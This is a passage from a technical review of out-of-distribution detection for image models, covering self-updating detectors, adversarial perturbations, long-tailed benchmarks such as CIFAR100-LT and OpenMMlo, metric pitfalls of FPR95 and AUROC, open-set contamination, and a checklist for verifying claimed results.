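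The order of the images matters when the updated model determines which images it is updated with next. Suppose a class centre starts at 0 with the weight of one image, and the detector accepts any feature within 1 of the centre and averages it in. If features arrive at 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7, the detector accepts all three, and the centre moves to 0.45, then 0.77, then 1.0. In the opposite order, it rejects 1.7 and 1.4 and accepts only 0.9, so the centre ends at 0.45.

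AdaNeg and DOTA largely avoid this feedback because both use CLIP's original text features, which never change, to determine what to learn. The order of the images doesn't affect DOTA's final class means, but it does affect the predictions made before then. For AdaNeg, Zhang and Zhang shuffled the test images in three ways and found that AUROC varied by only 0.0005. However, random shuffling spreads the OOD images evenly through the stream, and the memory started empty for each OOD collection. The test therefore doesn't cover a camera that might see only listed animals for months, then a week of lynxes, then a hiker.

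Updating the detector also means that the held-out scores are no longer comparable with the scores of new images. The p-value guarantee requires the detector to treat both sets of images in the same way, so the user has to rescore the held-out images after every update. Rescoring isn't enough for AdaNeg, because the algorithm, as written, adds a confident image to the memory before calculating its adaptive score. The detector therefore compares that image partly with itself, which it wouldn't do for a held-out image scored without entering the memory.

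An easy safeguard is to have a person check every image before it enters a rare class. In the lynx example, that would mean looking at 35 of 10,000 photographs.

### Deliberate changes to an image

Someone who wants an unlisted image to pass can also alter it on purpose. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, made small, targeted changes to the pixels of 128 CIFAR-10 images so that detectors set up for CIFAR-100 would accept them. No pixel value changed by more than 1/255 of its full range, which is too little for a person to notice. The first three detectors in the table used a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and the last used CLIP with the names of both the ID and the OOD classes:

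| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Highest class probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| CLIP with class names | 0.947 | Below 0.10 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually scored the altered images as more in-distribution than real ID images. Averaging the scores of several detectors and using lower-resolution images each made the attack less effective. The relative Mahalanobis score was the most robust, but larger changes to the images could lower its AUROC further.

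These experiments assumed full access to the model, which an attacker has if the detector uses a public copy of CLIP. They date from 2022, so they provide little evidence about newer detectors built to resist such changes. The p-value guarantee does not protect against altered images, because it limits only how often the detector flags ID images. Detectors that update themselves face an added risk, because accepting altered images can shift their model of the accepted classes and make them more likely to accept later altered images.

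## Measuring detection on long-tailed open-world data

Most published detection scores come from a few public image collections, and how researchers put those collections together affects the scores. Testing a detector that must accept rare classes and reject unlisted ones requires a training set with classes of very unequal size, an ID test set, and an open set of images from classes outside the list.

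### Building a long-tailed test

Researchers usually take a balanced dataset and delete training images until the classes are unequal. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, follow the usual pattern, in which class sizes fall exponentially. With $K$ classes in order of size, $n_1$ images in the largest and an imbalance ratio of $\rho$, class $i$ keeps

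$$n_i = n_1\,\rho^{-(i-1)/(K-1)}$$

In CIFAR100-LT, the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest, and each class is about 4.5% smaller than the next largest. About 10,900 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images remain, and 30 classes have fewer than 20 images each.

The table adds three larger datasets, with the sizes that Yang and colleagues give for them:

| Dataset | Classes | Images | Largest class | Smallest class | Ratio |
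| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR100-LT | 100 | 10,900 | 500 | 5 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,800 | 1,280 | 5 | 256 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 184,500 | 4,980 | 5 | 996 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,500 | – | – | – |

iNaturalist 2018 needed no cutting. It consists of photographs of wild species, and people photograph some species far more often than others.

The ID test set is usually balanced, so the 30 smallest classes of CIFAR100-LT make up 2.9% of the training images but 30% of the test images. If ID images in deployment followed the training proportions, only 2.9% of them would show those classes.

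*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) uses the standard out-of-distribution test sets. It pairs CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT each with six datasets: house numbers, textures, two sets of scenes, Tiny ImageNet, and the other CIFAR dataset. It pairs ImageNet-LT with ImageNet-1K-OOD, which has 50,000 images from 1,000 other classes.

Some medical studies instead treat the common classes as ID and the rare ones as OOD. This is a different task, because a detector can do well by flagging whatever is rare.

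### Images with captions in OpenMMlo

These datasets have class labels but no captions, so they aren't enough by themselves to train a vision-language model. Yang and colleagues therefore built OpenMMlo, a set of about 740,000 image-caption pairs with images from ImageNet-LT, Places-LT and iNaturalist 2018. They generated the captions with InstructBLIP, prompting it for a detailed description that included size, location, colour and surroundings, and then masked words that name the class. The open set is 18,000 images that come with ImageNet-LT.

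Machine-written captions make a dataset of this size practical, but they also bring in knowledge from InstructBLIP's training. The published caption for a red panda lists its diet and the countries where it lives, which the photograph doesn't show. A class with only five images can therefore have captions from a model trained on many more images of that class.

The caption for an obscure beetle may be no more specific than "an insect on a leaf", or it may give the wrong species. Yang and colleagues found that word frequencies in the captions were about as uneven as the class sizes, so the text is long-tailed too, but this finding doesn't show whether the captions are accurate.

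The published example captions from the training and test sets contain masks, but the one from the open set leaves the word "suitcase" unmasked. If the other open-set captions are also unmasked, a detector that reads captions could separate ID from OOD just by looking for a mask. The open-set example also may not be OOD, because its caption says the suitcase contains socks, and "sock" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

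The open set is also narrow, because OpenMMlo has none for Places-LT or iNaturalist 2018, although unlisted species would be the most useful test for a forest camera. A user could make one by removing some of iNaturalist's 8,142 species from the training data. The removed species should include both common and rare ones, or the test would again reward a detector for flagging rare species.

Yang and colleagues tested detection on CIFAR100-LT and did not report AUROC or FPR95 on OpenMMlo. Two long-tailed detectors from later in 2025, one by Udayangani and colleagues and the other from *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, were also tested on the older datasets. Anyone who tests a new detector on OpenMMlo may therefore find no earlier result to compare it with.

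### What FPR95 can hide

The threshold used for FPR95, like any single threshold, can reject every image of a rare class, because it only has to accept 95% of the ID images overall. Suppose 500 of a test's 10,000 ID images show tail classes. If those 500 score lower than every OOD image and the other 9,500 score higher, FPR95 is 0% and AUROC is 0.95, which both look excellent even though the detector rejects every tail-class image at that threshold.

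More generally, if tail classes make up a share $q$ of the ID test images, the share of tail images that the detector accepts can be as low as

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{0.05}{q}\right)$$

If tail images make up 5% of the in-distribution test images ($q$ = 5%), a threshold that accepts 95% of the in-distribution images could reject the whole tail. In the balanced CIFAR100-LT test, the 30 smallest classes make up 30% of the images, so the threshold must accept at least 83% of the images in those classes. If these images score low, they pull the threshold down and more OOD images pass. But a camera's owner will probably set the threshold on ordinary photographs, few of which show rare species. That threshold will be higher and may reject most of the tail.

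AUROC also depends on the mix of ID images. If group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of them, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_g q_g\,\text{AUROC}_g$$

where $\text{AUROC}_g$ compares only that group with the OOD images. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.60 for tail images and 0.97 for the rest. Its overall AUROC is 0.95 if the tail is 5% of the test and 0.86 if it is 30%.

The remedy is to report results for each group of classes. Yang and colleagues already split classes this way for classification, into those with more than 100 training images, those with 20 to 100, and those with fewer than 20. The same groups work for detection. Here are two invented detectors on the test with 10,000 ID images, each at a threshold that accepts 95% of them:

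| Share of ID images accepted | More than 100 | 20 to 100 | Fewer than 20 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Detector B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If both accept the same share of OOD images, they have the same FPR95.

Many papers also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. When OOD is the positive class, precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. AUPR reflects false alarms better than AUROC does when OOD images are rare. But a random score gets an AUPR of about 0.5 when half the test images are OOD and about 0.01 when 1% are, so AUPRs are comparable only between tests with the same share of OOD images.

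A table of detection results should also include classification accuracy on ID images, because someone who looked only at AUROC might choose a detector that misclassifies many of them. When Wang and colleagues, who introduced PASCL, compared six earlier detectors on CIFAR10-LT, SOFL had the second-highest AUROC, at 0.911, but the lowest accuracy, at 54.4%. Its accuracy was 89.1% when it was trained on the balanced CIFAR-10.

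### Listed objects in the open set

An image in the open set may contain an object from the list of known classes. If a detector recognises the object and accepts the image, this is counted as an error. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) counted how many of 400 random images from each of 12 OOD collections for ImageNet showed one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Some of the class names overlapped. For example, Places has "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". Other images happened to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

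The table compares these counts with results from Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, who ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier. The last column shows the lowest FPR95 of the 21 on each full collection:

| Collection | Images with a listed object | Lowest FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
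| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% |

If a detector accepted images with listed objects as readily as other ID images, its FPR95 on Places would be at least 57%. The best detector's FPR95 was 25.3%, so it rejected many images in which a person could find a listed object. Whether those rejections are mistakes depends on what the user wants. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it contains no listed object, even in the background. Someone sorting photographs by their main subject might prefer to flag an ocean scene as OOD even if it includes a strip of seashore.

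Contamination also hides differences between detectors. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of Species, a vision transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with the highest class probability as the score and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. Before the removal, more than 85% of the Species images counted as one strong detector's mistakes contained listed objects.

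ImageNet-1K-OOD is the open set for ImageNet-LT, so its contamination matters for the long-tailed results. A detector that treated the contaminated images like other ID images could not get an AUROC above about 0.84. PASCL, EAT and COCL scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on this test, and contamination may explain part of the gap between their scores and 1.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner collection, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 classes. They checked every image themselves and left out doubtful cases. For example, they would not count a Sumatran orangutan as OOD, because ImageNet's class has the plain name "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger collection, ImageNet-OOD, as 31,807 images from 637 classes, which people also checked for listed objects.

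### Harder test sets

The older collections have also become so easy that they no longer separate good detectors from better ones. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.995 and an FPR95 of 2.2% on iNaturalist plants when the negative labels come from a general English word list. The same method has an FPR95 of 54.9% when they come from a list of common words, so a nearly perfect score on this collection may depend more on the vocabulary than on the method.

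*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) creates harder tests by dividing existing datasets. For ImageNet-X, they grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes under 558 parent classes and split each group, so that Dalmatians are ID and Great Pyrenees are OOD. Each side has 500 classes and 25,000 images. Both sides come from the same source, so a detector can't rely on differences in how the photographs look. However, not every OOD class has a close relative on the ID side, because with 558 parents for 1,000 classes, at least 116 parents have only one class.

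ImageNet-FS-X applies the same split to newly collected photographs, artistic versions and corrupted images of the ImageNet classes. The detector should still accept a drawing of a Dalmatian and reject a drawing of a Great Pyrenees. A further test uses iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs, with 91 randomly chosen species as ID, and 90 other species and photographs with no animal as OOD.

Noda and colleagues compared nine CLIP-based methods, and the table gives the AUROCs of six. "Usual" combines plants, textures and OpenImage-O, and "near" combines SSB-hard and NINCO. CoOp learns its prompts from 16 photographs per class and uses MCM's score.

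| Method | Usual | Near | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCM | 0.905 | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.688 | 0.764 |
| NegLabel | 0.948 | 0.704 | 0.722 | 0.685 | 0.787 |
| EOE | 0.931 | 0.679 | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.627 |
| CLIPN | 0.938 | 0.825 | 0.771 | 0.698 | 0.616 |
| CoOp | 0.924 | 0.675 | 0.766 | 0.694 | 0.714 |
| NegPrompt | 0.927 | 0.769 | 0.810 | 0.751 | 0.576 |

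NegLabel ranks first of the nine methods on the usual collections, eighth on ImageNet-X and first again on iWildCam. NegPrompt ranks fifth, first and last on the same three tests. Rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the methods, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It is 0.90 between ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X, so the change in appearance lowers the scores but hardly affects the order. It is only 0.22 between the usual collections and ImageNet-X, and −0.43 between ImageNet-X and iWildCam. With nine methods, neither of these last two figures is reliably different from zero, so a good rank on one test in either pair is weak evidence of a good rank on the other.

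NegLabel's fall on ImageNet-X makes sense, because it picks words far from the ID class names, while the OOD classes there are close to them. Its success on iWildCam is harder to interpret. CLIP named only 7.6% of the ID animals correctly at familiar camera locations, so detectors built on it can hardly have relied on telling species apart. They may have done well mainly on the photographs with no animal. CoOp, trained on 16 photographs per class, raised accuracy to 40.8%, but its AUROC was lower than MCM's.

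The hardest set so far comes from mistakes in ImageNet. A recent re-labelling project could not match 2,597 of the 50,000 validation images to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two people examine each one with the help of a reverse image search, a description by GPT-5.4 and examples of similar classes. A third person joined them for disputed images. The reviewers found an object from the 1,000 classes in 962 images and could not settle 980. The remaining 655 show 522 things outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

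People had already mistaken these images for listed classes, so they are difficult by design. ImageNet's training images probably contain similar errors, some of which a classifier trained on them may have learned. With EVA02-L, the lowest FPR95 was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight CLIP-like models without ImageNet training. These are the FPR95 figures for the smallest model, for the largest SigLIP 2 model they tried, and for the average of all eight:

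| Score | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP 2 | Average of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score without negative labels | 87.0% | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| NegLabel, words from WordNet | 80.2% | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| EOE | 79.7% | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| NegLabel, similar things named by a language model | 73.4% | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| NegLabel, true names of the OOD classes | 33.6% | 6.0% | 13.8% |

For the fourth row, a language model listed 20 classes closely related to each ImageNet class, which gave about 19,600 negative labels. These labels worked much better than the more distant words from WordNet. The last row uses names that no user would have in advance, but it shows that the models represent most of these images well enough to separate them. With CLIP-B/16, NegLabel's FPR95 was 25.4% on the usual four collections, so its 80.2% here gives an idea of how much the choice of test matters.

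### Classes the model has already seen

A class that is rare in a benchmark's training set may be common in a model's pre-training data. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) does not compare its networks with fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist 2018, arguing that CLIP has already seen plenty of data from the tail classes. This objection is strong for ImageNet-LT, where CLIP reached 69.6% accuracy on the rarest classes without fine-tuning, but weaker for iNaturalist 2018, where its accuracy was only 5.5%. CLIP may have seen images of the 8,142 species in iNaturalist 2018, but it had not learned to match most of them with their names.

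Pre-training is useful to someone who wants a working detector, but a comparison of two methods for handling imbalance has to give both the same pre-training. Udayangani and colleagues start with a network pre-trained on ImageNet and report a gain of 10.6 points in tail-class accuracy on CIFAR10-LT over earlier methods. ImageNet has several classes of ships and several of trucks, which are both tail classes in CIFAR10-LT, so the pre-training may account for part of the gain.

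A model may also have been trained on the OOD classes. EVA02-L was trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K before its final training on the 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K. Its classes are OOD by the usual definition because they are outside the 1,000, but the results can't show how the detector would perform on something new to the model.

Training with outlier images creates a more direct problem if they include the test's OOD classes, because the detector then only has to recognise classes it has trained on. The test suite in *OpenOOD* (2022) had this overlap. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) removed it by requiring that the outlier training images, validation images and OOD test images share no classes.

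### Checking a claimed result

OpenOOD v1.5 is a free tool that makes claims easier to check by running about 40 methods under common conditions, with near-OOD and far-OOD images in separate groups. Its results show that testing on one dataset isn't enough, because the ranking of methods can reverse on another. On the near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.906, while ASH, which alters a network's activations before scoring, had 0.753. On the near-OOD images for ImageNet, ASH had 0.782 and the nearest-neighbour score 0.711. None of the tool's four standard benchmarks is long-tailed, so users have to create the imbalance by removing more training images from some classes than from others.

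The other tool is pytorch-ood, a Python library. *PyTorch-OOD* (Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier, 2022) introduced it with ready-made detectors, datasets and trained models. *pytorch-ood* (Kirchheim, Langer and Ortmeier, 2026) presents the current library, and pepy.tech's *pytorch-ood* page dates version 0.4.0 to 5 October 2026. The library gives outliers higher scores, according to its project description on Ecosyste.ms. A user who expects familiar images to score higher would turn an AUROC of 0.90 into 0.10.

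With either tool, a reader could check a claimed result as follows:

1. List everything the model learned from, including pre-training images, outlier images and machine-written captions. Look for the test's tail classes and OOD classes among them.
2. Count the training images in each class and work out what share of the ID test images the tail makes up. If the share is 5% or less, FPR95 can't show whether the detector accepts any tail images.
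3. Look at the OOD images with the most familiar scores, since listed objects are most likely to turn up there. Report results with and without the contaminated images.
4. Check which way the score runs and which class counts as positive. OpenOOD v1.5 treats OOD as positive, so its FPR95, like PASCL's, is a share of ID images flagged, not of OOD images accepted.
5. Make sure that the method's settings, such as the number of neighbours or the prompt template, come from validation images. For ImageNet, OpenOOD v1.5 takes its OOD validation images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies test images, so a result on OpenImage-O may be slightly flattering.
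6. Run a simple detector on the same features, such as MCM or the cosine with a stored neighbour. If the claim is about imbalance, train both methods on the same long-tailed images and repeat the training at least three times.
7. Set one threshold on held-out ID images. Report the share of ID images accepted in the many-, medium- and few-image groups, the share of OOD images accepted, AUROC for each group, AUPR with the OOD share, and ID accuracy.
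8. Give separate results for far-OOD and near-OOD images, with NINCO or ImageNet-X among the latter. For a small set, add the margin of error. With the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k it is up to 3.9 percentage points either way, so a lead of two points there means little.
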